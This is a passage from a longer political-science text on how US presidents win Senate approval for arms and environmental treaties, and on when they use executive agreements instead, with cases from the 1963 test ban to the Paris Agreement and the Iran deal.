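| Chemical Weapons Convention | 74–26 (1997) | 7 | 28 conditions and a merger of agencies that Jesse Helms wanted |
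| New START | 71–26 (2010) | 6 | About $85 billion for nuclear weapons work |
| Kigali Amendment | 69–27 (2022) | 5 | A domestic law already in force and industry support |

### The test ban of 1963

American and Soviet negotiators had argued for years over how to police a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites, because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped his absolute opposition to inspections. But he would accept only two or three, according to the Arms Control Association, and the Americans wanted more. The following July the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They finished the text in less than two weeks.

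Kennedy submitted the treaty to the Senate three days after the signing. His *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963) called it the first concrete result of eighteen years of effort to limit the arms race. Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and John Stennis, who headed its Preparedness Subcommittee, opposed it. However, The Press (1963), a New Zealand newspaper, reported in September that the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, would vote for it. Dirksen expected a letter from Kennedy to calm senators who feared that the ban would help Russia.

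In the letter, Kennedy promised to continue testing underground, maintain the weapons laboratories and stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted such safeguards in return for their support. In the debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a senator asked whether the treaty would restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, and J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, cited Kennedy's assurance in the letter that it would not.

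The Limited Test Ban Treaty entered into force on October 10, 1963, 66 days after it was signed. It allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out well over half of its 1,054 nuclear tests underground after that date. Senators in 1963 therefore did not have to decide whether the weapons would last without testing, the question that divided the Senate in 1999.

### Helms and the chemical weapons treaty

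President George H. W. Bush signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, a week before he left office. It bans the production and possession of chemical weapons and lets inspectors check chemical plants. Clinton submitted it to the Senate that November. A vote was due in September 1996, but Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty, and the administration, expecting to lose, asked the Senate's leaders to cancel the vote.

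The Chemical Weapons Convention was going to enter into force in April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. Its parties would then restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so the American chemical industry had a reason to want ratification. In 1985 Congress had ordered the military to destroy most of the country's chemical weapons, so senators were not giving up an arsenal they meant to keep.

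Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the treaty and could block it there. He had long wanted to abolish several independent foreign-policy agencies. In April 1997 the administration announced that it would merge two of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the US Information Agency, into the State Department. Helms let the treaty go to the floor but voted against it, so if the merger was a concession to him, it secured a Senate vote but not his support.

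The administration and its allies negotiated a resolution of ratification with Republican senators that included 28 agreed conditions. Under one, no chemical sample that inspectors took in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory. Helms and others wanted five more conditions that would have blocked or delayed ratification, such as a requirement that Russia ratify first. The Senate struck these out one by one, and each vote needed only a simple majority.

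Dole endorsed the revised package the day before the vote. On the day of the vote, Clinton wrote to Trent Lott, the majority leader, that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other countries used its provisions on sharing technology to spread chemical weapons. Lott then announced that he would vote for it. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour.

### Why a dove pays more than a hawk

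Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, studied what presidents concede to win senators' consent to arms treaties. They define a hawk as someone who will give up more at home for a stronger position abroad than a dove will. They argue that a dove could have made peace with China, contrary to the common view that only a hawk like Richard Nixon could, but would have had to concede more. They call this extra concession the ratification premium, and it usually takes the form of more military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover.

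They built a formal model to explain it. Suppose the United States devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military and its rival devotes a share *f*. Each American politician values the result at

(1 − *m*) + γ × *m* / (*m* + *f*).

The first part is what remains for other uses. The second is the American share of whatever the two countries are competing for, multiplied by γ, which measures how much the politician cares about it. Hawks have a high γ and want a large military. A politician with a low enough γ thinks the country already spends too much on its military and would cut it even if the rival did not cut its own.

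The president and a specialist senator know whether the rival will keep its promises, but the pivotal senator, whose vote completes the two-thirds majority, does not. The president proposes a treaty, the specialist decides whether to endorse it, and the pivotal senator votes. She wants to approve the treaty if the rival will comply and reject it otherwise.

In a simple example, a rival promises to scrap some of its missiles. The pivotal senator would accept American cuts of up to 60 missiles if she were sure that the rival would comply, and none otherwise. A hawkish president would not sign such a treaty with a cheat, so she can infer from his signature that the cuts are safe, and she votes yes. If the president is instead a dove who would cut 60 missiles whatever the rival did, she learns nothing from his signature. If she always approved his treaties, he could get the cuts even when the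 rival was cheating.

The specialist could reassure the pivotal senator, but specialists on defence tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues. Suppose this one will endorse cuts of at most 40 missiles, and only if the rival will comply. A dovish president can propose 40 and be certain of ratification, or propose 60 without the endorsement and risk defeat. If he proposes 60, the senator has to reject the treaty often enough that a president who knew the rival was cheating would gain nothing on average by proposing it. If such a president would gain *G* from the cuts and lose *c* from a public defeat, Kreps and colleagues show that she must ratify with probability *c* / (*c* + *G*). When *G* is 20 and *c* is 30, she approves the treaty 60 percent of the time, and sound treaties fail along with bad ones.

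The dovish president's remaining option is to offer the specialist something in return for her endorsement. Suppose that, compared with having no treaty, cuts of 60 would leave her worse off by 5 if the rival complies and by 15 if it cheats. She would then accept an offer she values at 10 only if she knew that the rival would comply. The other senators can see the offer, so they can trust her endorsement even though she got something for it, because she would have demanded more to support a bad treaty. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by acting differently, he offers her just enough, which here is 5.

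The more dovish the president, the deeper the cuts he proposes and the more he has to pay. If he pays, he chooses the cuts that would suit someone whose γ was halfway between his own and the specialist's. He may also decide the price is too high and either propose the smaller cut or risk defeat.

Senators from the other party may also want to deny the president a victory. In the model, this has the same effect as making them more hawkish. A hawk with no partisan motive and a moderate with a strong one can vote the same way and demand the same concessions, so an observer can't tell them apart by their behaviour. Political polarization raises the premium for Democratic presidents whichever motive is at work.

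The model makes two simplifications that matter when applying it. It treats the rival's concession as fixed, so the president cannot use a difficult Senate to get better terms abroad, which would be possible under the Schelling conjecture. It also assumes that the treaty and the payment take effect together or not at all, which is rarely true in practice.

### Nixon and Carter, Bush and Obama

Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms agreements between the United States and Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine. The Senate approved all nine, never with more than six votes against, though two agreements on underground testing waited 14 and 16 years for approval. Democrats signed six. The Senate approved four of these, rejected the comprehensive test ban and never voted on SALT II. With so few cases, the difference in approval rates is not statistically significant. To find out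 what presidents had given up to win approval, the researchers compared two pairs of treaties using archives, press reports and interviews.

The first pair came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union. In 1972 Nixon signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles, known together as SALT I. Democrats controlled the Senate, but it approved each by 88 votes to 2. Nixon did make concessions. The Joint Chiefs wanted new weapons, so the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, though Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that it was "determined to do" this "anyway". Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, accepted a promise that the next agreement would give the two sides equal limits.

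Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. By then he had cancelled the B-1 bomber and called for eliminating nuclear weapons, and many senators thought him soft on defence. After the 1978 elections, one of his staff estimated that he had to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. He won the Joint Chiefs' support fairly easily, but struggled to find a senator to vouch for the treaty. Senator Henry Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, who wanted to run for president, also opposed it.

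That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military questions. Nunn said in July that he would support the treaty only in return for a substantially larger defence budget, and then asked for real growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. Carter had proposed 3 percent and resisted going higher for months, partly because inflation was high and partly because three senators who favoured arms control had warned him against building up the weapons that the treaty left out. On December 12 Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. Nunn was still not fully satisfied, and days later joined 18 other senators in a letter about America's military decline.

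The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, and Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside. Kreps and colleagues think he had been close to a deal, and they quote the political scientist Dan Caldwell's view that the Senate would have approved the treaty in August. This is hard to verify. The Foreign Relations Committee sent the treaty to the floor in November by 9 votes to 6, short of the two-thirds majority needed there, and it is unclear how many senators Nunn could have brought with him. The effect of the invasion is easier to explain with the model. Senators had become less willing to believe that the Soviet Union would behave well after the cuts, so they wanted more in return for their consent.

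The second pair is easier to compare because the treaties were so alike. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads. Negotiators produced it in five months, and it relied on inspections under an older treaty. John Kerry called it flimsy, but most Democrats preferred it to nothing, and the Senate approved it in 2003 with no votes against.

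Barack Obama's New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Because it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, the cuts in George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty were deeper by some counts. Obama's officials expected an easy vote. But he had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Senator Jeff Sessions argued that people who held that view could not be effective negotiators. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told researchers that senators would have taken Bush's word for such a deal but did not trust Obama to have made the best one.

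Republicans left the negotiations largely to Jon Kyl, who had organized the defeat of the test ban. Administration officials had at least 30 exchanges with him between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama submitted the treaty, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernize the nuclear weapons complex, and he added $4.1 billion after Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections. Kyl still came out against a vote that year. Obama kept the offer in place and won the endorsement of Bob Corker of Tennessee, where the plans included a new uranium plant. He also wrote to the Senate that the treaty would not limit missile defences. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents published an article supporting the treaty.

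The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on December 22, 2010, with about a third of the Republicans in favour. No American-Russian arms treaty approved by the Senate had previously drawn so many votes against. The treaty's one permitted extension ended in February 2026, but the US nuclear modernization programme continues.

The comparison supports the claim that Democratic presidents have to concede more, though other things had changed between 2003 and 2010. Russia had invaded Georgia, the two parties were further apart, and senators had a new inspection system to examine in New START because the old one had expired. SALT II fits the model less well than New START does. In the model, the president has to make concessions to a specialist who is more hawkish than the pivotal senator, but voting scores place Nunn slightly to the pivotal senator's left. The Chemical Weapons Convention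 is outside the comparison, but it suggests that the president who seeks approval matters as well as the one who signed, because Clinton had to make concessions even though Bush had signed it.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and the value of a hawk

Ronald Reagan seems to be the clearest case of a hawk's advantage. He had made his name in foreign policy by attacking détente, the easing of tension with Moscow. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve his treaty with the Soviet Union banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles. But his partner, Mikhail Gorbachev, was a dove, and that did not visibly make the treaty harder for Gorbachev to get accepted at home.

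In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, a 2025 article in *International Security*, Goldfien argues that hawks should be better placed to make peace in democracies, where leaders face competitive elections, and doves in autocracies. Voters know less about foreign affairs than leaders do, and they believe a hawk who says it is time to make peace. An autocrat can go ahead without convincing voters, so a dove is free to act on his preferences. The officials who can restrain an autocrat usually know as much as he does, so a hawk has no special power to persuade them.

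Much of Goldfien's evidence is about how Reagan and Gorbachev saw each other. Nixon met Gorbachev in July 1986 and encouraged him to deal with Reagan rather than wait for a more dovish president. After Reagan's death, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Gorbachev replaced his own hawkish foreign minister with an ally and felt little need to explain his policy to the public. Goldfien found no sign that Reagan worried about whether Soviet opinion would let Gorbachev deliver. He tells a similar story about Israel's hawkish prime minister, Menachem Begin, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in the 1970s.

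Both of these cases ended in agreement, so they can show how a hawk and a dove made peace but not how often such pairs fail. Goldfien is also trying to explain better relations between rivals, which need not involve a ratification vote. Reagan's large majority in the Senate may owe as much to Gorbachev, who was eager for arms control, as to Reagan's own reputation, whereas Carter had to defend a treaty with the government that invaded Afghanistan.

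### Environmental treaties and existing law

Environmental treaties, unlike arms treaties, usually impose costs on particular industries and often require new domestic laws. Bang, Hovi and Sprinz, in *US presidents and the failure to ratify multilateral environmental agreements*, count 11 major environmental treaties that presidents signed between 1989 and 2011 but the United States did not ratify. Seven stalled in the Senate, and presidents never submitted the other four, which include the Kyoto Protocol.

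Before 1990, they argue, the United States often led such negotiations because its own laws were already stricter than most. It could press other countries to adopt rules that American firms already followed, which left Congress with little to do. Later treaties more often required controversial legislation. Opponents in the Senate can force supporters of such a law to find 60 votes, and the House has to pass it too. A treaty can therefore have 67 senators behind it in principle and still stall because Congress can't agree on how to carry it out. Nine of the ten environmental treaties before the Senate in May 2012 dated from 1990 or later, compared with 12 of the 22 other treaties.

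The Montreal Protocol of 1987 fits the earlier pattern. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and the Environmental Protection Agency had the legal authority to go further. American producers therefore expected more regulation at home whatever other countries did. Prasad (2017), in *The Truth Behind International Climate Agreements*, applies Putnam's theory to the treaty and emphasizes how an industry views the no-agreement outcome. Without an agreement, American CFC producers might have faced rules that did not apply to their foreign competitors. Their main lobby group endorsed international limits in 1986, and the Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0 in March 1988.

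Two failed treaties show more about what existing law can do. Bang traced both through Congress in *Signed but not ratified*. The first, the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers conservation and who profits from genetic resources such as plants. Clinton signed it in 1993. Biotechnology firms had worried about their patents, but separate trade negotiations had protected those patents, and companies including Merck and Monsanto supported ratification. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 3 in June 1994, with seven understandings attached.

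Farmers' and ranchers' groups, however, feared that the treaty would bring new restrictions on how they used their land. Thirty-five Republican senators wrote that they would vote against it as it stood, one more than they needed to block it, and the Democratic leader cancelled the vote. The administration assured the senators that existing law was sufficient and that the treaty would not restrict property rights. They didn't believe it, partly because the treaty left many questions to later conferences. Even if domestic law already covers a treaty's obligations, as the administration said it did here, that is not enough when senators doubt that the coverage will last.

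The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, supports the finding more directly. Its parties can add chemicals to the list on precautionary grounds, though each country may opt out of an addition. American law at the time required the EPA to show clear evidence of harm before it restricted a chemical. Democrats proposed bills requiring the EPA to regulate newly listed chemicals, while Republicans proposed bills without that requirement. No version passed, although both George W. Bush and Obama wanted to ratify the convention, and the United States is still not a party.

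Bang found little evidence that election surprises or divided government explain these failures. Clinton signed the biodiversity treaty and sought approval within the same Congress, which had a Democratic majority. The chemicals bills failed under both parties. Bang concludes that presidents overestimated their ability to build a compromise between the industries that stood to lose from a treaty and the groups that wanted it.

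In 2012 Bang and colleagues suggested that senators from both parties might support a demanding climate treaty if the United States acted first at home, though they thought this unlikely. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in 2016, became a partial test of this idea. It phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in cooling equipment. HFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

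In December 2020 Congress passed a law to cut American production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent over 15 years, in line with the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Chemical and air-conditioning manufacturers had invested in substitutes and lobbied for both the law and the amendment. President Joe Biden submitted the amendment to the Senate in November 2021. If the United States had stayed out, it would have faced the same limits at home and, from 2033, restrictions on HFC trade with the parties. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to add a declaration asking the secretary of state to seek an end to China's status as a developing country under the protocol. The declaration addressed a complaint that had helped defeat the Kyoto Protocol in the United States, but it changed no country's obligations and other governments did not have to accept it. The amendment passed in September 2022 by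 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour.

The finding therefore fits Montreal, the chemicals convention and Kigali well, and biodiversity less well. These cases support the pattern better than the causal claim. Congress probably passed the HFC law, and the Senate later approved the amendment, because the affected industry wanted both. A government could not expect to get an unpopular treaty through by passing the domestic law first, since the same opponents would resist the law.

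### What a side payment can buy

The cases suggest that concessions work best when they go to someone whom other senators follow, or who controls access to the floor. Kreps and colleagues expect a concession for an endorsement on security to take the form of defence spending, because a senator who vouched for a treaty in return for an unrelated favour would lose credibility. The merger that Helms wanted was unrelated to chemical weapons, but he only had to let the treaty reach the floor, so nobody needed to believe his opinion of it.

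Presidents can promise spending to win senators' votes, but they can't make the senators vote for the treaty in return. Obama's offer did not win Kyl's vote, though the same money helped persuade Corker. Such spending can also lose votes on the left, as Carter's critics there warned him. It usually outlasts the dispute that produced it. Carter announced his defence increase and never got his treaty, while the weapons programme that Obama promised has outlived New START. A supporter of arms control has to weigh such spending against the cuts in the treaty. Kreps and colleagues point out that a dovish president can end up with a larger total military effort than a more moderate one, even though his treaty makes deeper cuts.

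Concessions are less useful when many groups stand to lose. In 2010 three senators tried to assemble 60 votes for a climate bill by writing in protections for many interests. Protections for coal-fired power companies were meant to win over Carl Levin of Michigan, and those for farmers were meant to win over Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas. The bill never reached a vote. By contrast, the HFC law affected a small number of manufacturers, most of which already favoured it.

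The table at the start of this section contains mainly treaties for which presidents thought the necessary concessions were acceptable, so it may not show what other treaties would require. In the model, a president makes concessions only if the treaty is worth more to him than what he gives up, which means that treaties needing the largest concessions never appear in the record. Presidents also negotiate with the Senate in mind. Kennedy's treaty passed in a form that avoided inspections and left the weapons laboratories with work to do, and nobody knows how the Senate would have voted on a complete ban in 1963.

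Bang and colleagues argue that presidents sign some treaties to please voters or leave a legacy, even when they are far short of the votes, so treaties that stall need not be near misses. Presidents then hold back the ones that would lose badly, which makes ratification look easier in the Senate's voting record than it is. Of the 15 arms agreements that Kreps and colleagues list, the Senate has voted down only the comprehensive test ban, which came to a vote because its supporters, unlike its opponents, had not counted the votes.

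## Choosing between a treaty, a statute and an executive agreement

Presidents make most international agreements without the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty requires. Barack Obama had to bargain with Republican senators over the New START arms treaty in 2010, but in 2016 he brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change without a Senate vote. The choice of form also affects how easily a later president can leave an agreement, and Donald Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice.

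### The available forms and the votes they need

In American law, a "treaty" is an agreement that the president submits to the Senate under Article II of the Constitution. Any other binding agreement is an executive agreement. According to The ALI Adviser, which published a draft chapter of the American Law Institute's guide to foreign relations law, the two have the same status under international law, so either gives another government the same legal promise. Presidents also make political commitments, which are not legally binding.

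| Form | Votes needed in Congress | Main legal limit | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all vote | May need a separate law to take effect at home | In practice the president, if the treaty allows withdrawal, though some scholars dispute his power to do so |
| Agreement approved by statute | Usually 60 senators to end debate, then a majority in each house | Must stay within what the statute allows | Presidents often claim the power, but others dispute it, especially for trade agreements |
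| Agreement under an earlier treaty | No new vote | Must fall within what the earlier treaty authorizes | In practice the president |
| Agreement on the president's own powers | None | Must rest on powers the Constitution gives him, whose extent is disputed | The president |
| Political commitment | None | Creates no duty in international law | The president, usually at once |

In the first 50 years under the Constitution, the United States made 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements. Between 1939 and 1989 it made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so treaties were less than 6 percent of the total. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports that treaties make up less than 7 percent of agreements since the Second World War era. These figures count a routine agreement on satellite launches the same as an arms treaty, so they understate how often presidents go to the Senate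 on the most important subjects.

Congress can authorize agreements in advance, as it did in 1792 when it let the postmaster general make arrangements with foreign postmasters. It can also approve a finished text, as both houses did in 1972 for the SALT I interim agreement on offensive missiles. If no existing law covers an agreement, the president needs a new law. That takes 60 senators to end debate, compared with 67 to approve a treaty if all 100 vote, but it also requires approval by the House of Representatives, where the other party may have a majority. Trade agreements can avoid the 60-vote step when Congress has agreed beforehand to limit debate. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty got only 48 votes, so it would have fallen short of the lower threshold too.

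Presidents rarely need a new law to make an international agreement, because they can usually rely on an existing one. According to a study cited by the American Law Institute's draft, 88.3 percent of the agreements made between 1946 and 1972 rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2 percent on a treaty, and 5.5 percent solely on the president's own authority. But some of the statutes that presidents rely on do not mention international agreements. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department cited an existing treaty and a law that appropriated the money as authority for an agreement to compensate Canada for flood control on the Columbia River.

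An earlier treaty can also authorize an executive agreement. In the 1950s the Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement with Japan on who could try American soldiers there for crimes. The Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements, knowing that this one was coming. It is unclear whether the Court would have ruled the same way if the Senate had not known.

The president's own powers are harder to define. The Supreme Court has let presidents settle claims against foreign governments on their own authority but has said little about how far that authority extends. The State Department has nevertheless cited only the president's constitutional powers as the legal basis for a security agreement with Ukraine and an agreement on the status of American forces in Ecuador.

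Political commitments raise fewer legal questions because they create no legal obligations. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, points out that governments can make them quickly and usually end them immediately, and that breaking one carries no legal sanction. Breaking one may still have political consequences.

### How the Paris Agreement avoided a Senate vote

The Paris Agreement was adopted under the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate approved by voice vote. In the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026), Susan Biniaz, the State Department's lead climate lawyer from 1989 to 2017, recalled that Republican senators wanted to be sure the convention's emissions aim was not legally binding. They also wanted some assurance, which she called "not ironclad", that the government would return to the Senate if a later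 agreement under the convention contained binding targets.

The Obama administration would therefore have found it hard to avoid submitting a new agreement with binding targets to the Senate, where it would probably have failed. Werksman writes that the administration knew a Republican-controlled Senate was unlikely to consent to a new climate treaty, so it worked to shape an agreement that the executive branch could join on its own authority.

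The negotiators did this by adopting New Zealand's proposal to make the procedures binding but not the targets. Each country must submit an emissions target, update it, explain it clearly enough for others to understand, report its emissions and accept a review. But it chooses the target itself, and missing the target does not violate the agreement. The United States proposed that countries set their own targets, which also avoided the Kyoto Protocol's division of countries into those with commitments and those without.

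At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the United States offered to cut emissions "in the range of 17%", a figure from a climate bill that had passed the House but not the Senate. Biniaz helped write wording that tied the offer to the legislation the administration expected, but the bill failed. The Copenhagen Accord was not a legal instrument, and many participants rejected it. *Paris Agreement on Climate Change* finds that the 2015 agreement closely reflects the Accord, which suggests that the Accord's design was not the main obstacle in 2009.

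Biniaz (2019) writes in *The Paris Agreement* that George W. Bush's Republican administration, late in its second term, also sought an agreement in which countries, including China, would choose their own non-binding actions. She thinks the administration ran out of time and lacked the credibility on climate to persuade other governments to give up the Kyoto model.

Before the Paris conference, Obama's officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that they would treat the result as an executive agreement if the targets were not binding. They relied on the president's own authority, the 1992 convention and existing legislation. Obama signed the instrument of acceptance on August 29, 2016, and deposited it on September 3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2016).

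In Putnam's terms, the administration moved the decision to a smaller Level II, made up mostly of the president and his agencies, instead of trying to enlarge the Senate's win-set. It could do this only because the other countries accepted targets that nobody could enforce. Critics of the agreement, including Bush after he had left office, have called it worthless for that reason. Biniaz answers that the European Union would have joined an agreement with binding, negotiated targets, but the United States and China would not have. She thinks the world is heading for less warming than it was before Paris. That improvement is hard to attribute to the agreement, since countries also had domestic reasons to cut emissions.

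### Whether it met the Senate's conditions of 1997

The Byrd-Hagel resolution was not limited to Kyoto. Biniaz argues that it technically does not apply to the Paris Agreement, because the American target is not binding, but that the agreement meets its test in spirit, because developing countries have the same procedural duties as industrial ones.

Her technical point seems right for the condition about developing countries, which concerned new mandatory emission commitments. It is weaker for the condition about serious harm to the American economy, because the Senate did not limit that condition to binding targets. Here Biniaz relies on the agreement's flexibility, since each country sets its own target, can change it later, and may miss it if meeting it would be too costly. A senator could reply that officials at home might still impose expensive regulations to meet a voluntary target,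 but that harm would come from domestic policy, which a president can adopt without any agreement.

Byrd told the Senate in 1997 that developing countries' limits had to be binding, and under the Paris Agreement they are not. But Chuck Hagel, who wrote the resolution with Byrd, told a House hearing in April 2019 that he had supported the agreement because it met the resolution's requirements. His testimony is better evidence than Biniaz's defense of the agreement, which she helped design. He had left the Senate by then, though, and nobody tested how many of his former Republican colleagues agreed with him.

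The resolution played little part in the later debate. According to another paper's summary, Biniaz's *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* calls it curious that neither the Trump administration nor the Senate seemed to use the resolution in judging whether to stay in the agreement. Twenty-two senators who urged Trump to withdraw wrote mainly about the risk of lawsuits, and did not argue that Obama should have submitted the agreement as a treaty. Biniaz takes this as support for Obama's choice of form. It may equally show that senators who wanted to leave saw no need to argue about how the country had joined.

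### Leaving, rejoining and leaving again

Trump announced on June 1, 2017, that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Under its terms, he could not give notice until November 4, 2019, three years after it entered into force, and the withdrawal took another year. The United States therefore left on November 4, 2020, the day after the presidential election. Joe Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was a party again 30 days later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office, and it took effect in January 2026.

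Trump could have stayed in the Paris Agreement and replaced Obama's target, a cut in emissions of 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025, with a weaker one. As Biniaz understands it, some officials in his first administration wanted this, while others wanted to leave the 1992 convention as well. Leaving only the Paris Agreement was a compromise. Several companies also campaigned publicly in 2017 for staying in. Biniaz saw less division inside the second administration, and companies were much quieter.

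In January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would also withdraw from the 1992 convention. The government had not yet given notice when Biniaz gave her interview. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so the United States will remain a party until at least January 2027. Biniaz thinks one motive may have been to make it harder for a later president to rejoin the Paris Agreement, as Biden did, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement.

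### Whether a president may leave a treaty alone

Because the Senate approved the convention but not the Paris Agreement, leaving the convention raises the new question of whether the Senate must also approve the withdrawal. The Constitution does not mention leaving treaties. Some scholars argue that withdrawal should require the Senate's approval, as ratification does.

Biniaz accepts the more common view, which the American Law Institute has adopted, that a president may withdraw from a treaty alone if international law allows it and neither the Senate's resolution of ratification nor a statute limits withdrawal. She reasons that the Senate can permit the president to join a treaty but cannot make him do so. If he was free not to ratify, she thinks it reasonable that he should be free to leave.

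Her interviewer, the Harvard law professor Jody Freeman, pointed out a gap in the argument. A president's freedom not to join an agreement does not automatically give him the power to undo it once it has become a legal obligation. In the same way, a president can veto a bill but cannot repeal it after signing it. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in *Goldwater v. Carter*, after Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. Since then presidents have regularly withdrawn from treaties on their own, and the longer Congress accepts the practice, the harder it becomes to challenge. A Senate that wants a say in withdrawal would do better to make that a condition in its resolution of ratification, though it is uncertain how a court would treat such a condition.

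If the United States does leave the convention, Biniaz sees three ways for a later president to return:

- The Senate could approve the convention again by two thirds.
- Congress could pass an ordinary law authorizing the president to rejoin.
- The president could rely on the Senate's original consent from 1992, which may still be valid.

Biniaz proposed in 2017 that a president could rely on the Senate's original consent to rejoin a treaty, and the law professor Jean Galbraith developed the idea at length. Their precedents are the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Congress had passed a law authorizing the president to join each one. In both cases, one president joined, another left, and a third rejoined under the same law. Biniaz asks why the Senate's consent should not survive a withdrawal if a statute does. She concedes that a Senate resolution is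 not a statute, and that the case would be weaker if the treaty had changed materially in the meantime.

If she is right, the United States could rejoin the convention 90 days after a president deposits a new instrument and the Paris Agreement 30 days after that. But other governments would know that the next president could reverse both decisions just as quickly.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The Iran deal of July 2015 was even looser. Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate, and Hollis describes it as probably the most prominent case of a president using a non-binding agreement to avoid the reporting rules for executive agreements.

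Congress insisted on a role anyway. Two months before the deal, it passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which gave legislators time to examine any agreement and a chance to vote against it. A treaty would have failed if 34 senators opposed it, but here the opponents needed 60 votes to end debate on a resolution of disapproval. They got 58, so the deal went ahead with the support of at most 42 senators. If the resolution had passed, Obama could have vetoed it, and overriding him would have taken two thirds of both houses.

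Trump ended American participation in the Iran deal in May 2018 without having to give notice or wait. Leaving the Paris Agreement took him more than three years because its exit rules were binding, which gave other countries time to adjust. Neither agreement's legal form stopped him from leaving, and Obama had made both without first winning over Republicans.

In 2026 Trump concluded his own memorandum of understanding with Iran. Hollis finds it unclear whether the memorandum is binding. The administration reported it to Congress but did not make clear whether it was acting under the 2015 review law or the general law on reporting agreements.

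### Do treaties last longer?

The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that American treaties stayed in force longer than executive agreements, but the Senate's consent may not be the reason. Presidents who expect a commitment to last have more reason to seek that consent, and foreign governments that need a lasting commitment have more reason to insist on it. An agreement that wins 67 votes is also likely to have support in both parties, which would protect it whatever its legal form.

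The climate agreements fit either explanation. The first Trump administration left the Paris Agreement but stayed in the 1992 convention. But the convention also required much less, and the second Trump administration, which had no internal opposition on climate, decided to leave it.

Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, has argued that agreements approved by both houses of Congress should replace most treaties. Such agreements need only ordinary majorities and give the House a say. The same law can approve an agreement and carry it out, so the country does not join and then fail to pass the legislation needed to comply. U.S. ratification of the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals stalled over such legislation. Hathaway also thinks these agreements are harder for a president to undo, since he cannot repeal a statute.

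A president may be unable to repeal the law approving an agreement but still able to end US obligations under it by notifying the other countries that the United States is leaving. *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (Zirpoli 2025) describes a continuing debate over whether the president may do this to a trade agreement without Congress. The cases of UNESCO and the International Labour Organization suggest that a statute that merely authorizes membership does little to prevent withdrawal. A statute that forbids withdrawal without Congress's approval would give other governments more assurance, although a president might challenge it in court.

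### What Congress has done about executive agreements

Congress has mostly asked for information about executive agreements. In 1972, after discovering military agreements it had known nothing about, it passed the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the State Department to send it every executive agreement within 60 days of entry into force. The act did not cover non-binding commitments. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* describes this as a potentially large loophole.

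Amendments that Congress passed in 2022, and that took effect in September 2023, closed part of this gap. The State Department must now submit monthly reports that cover each agreement after it is concluded and again after it enters into force, as well as non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. It must also cite the legal authority for each agreement or instrument and publish the texts within 120 days. The law still exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Molly Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, cites three law professors, including Hathaway, who learned through a lawsuit that the Defense Department had identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements.

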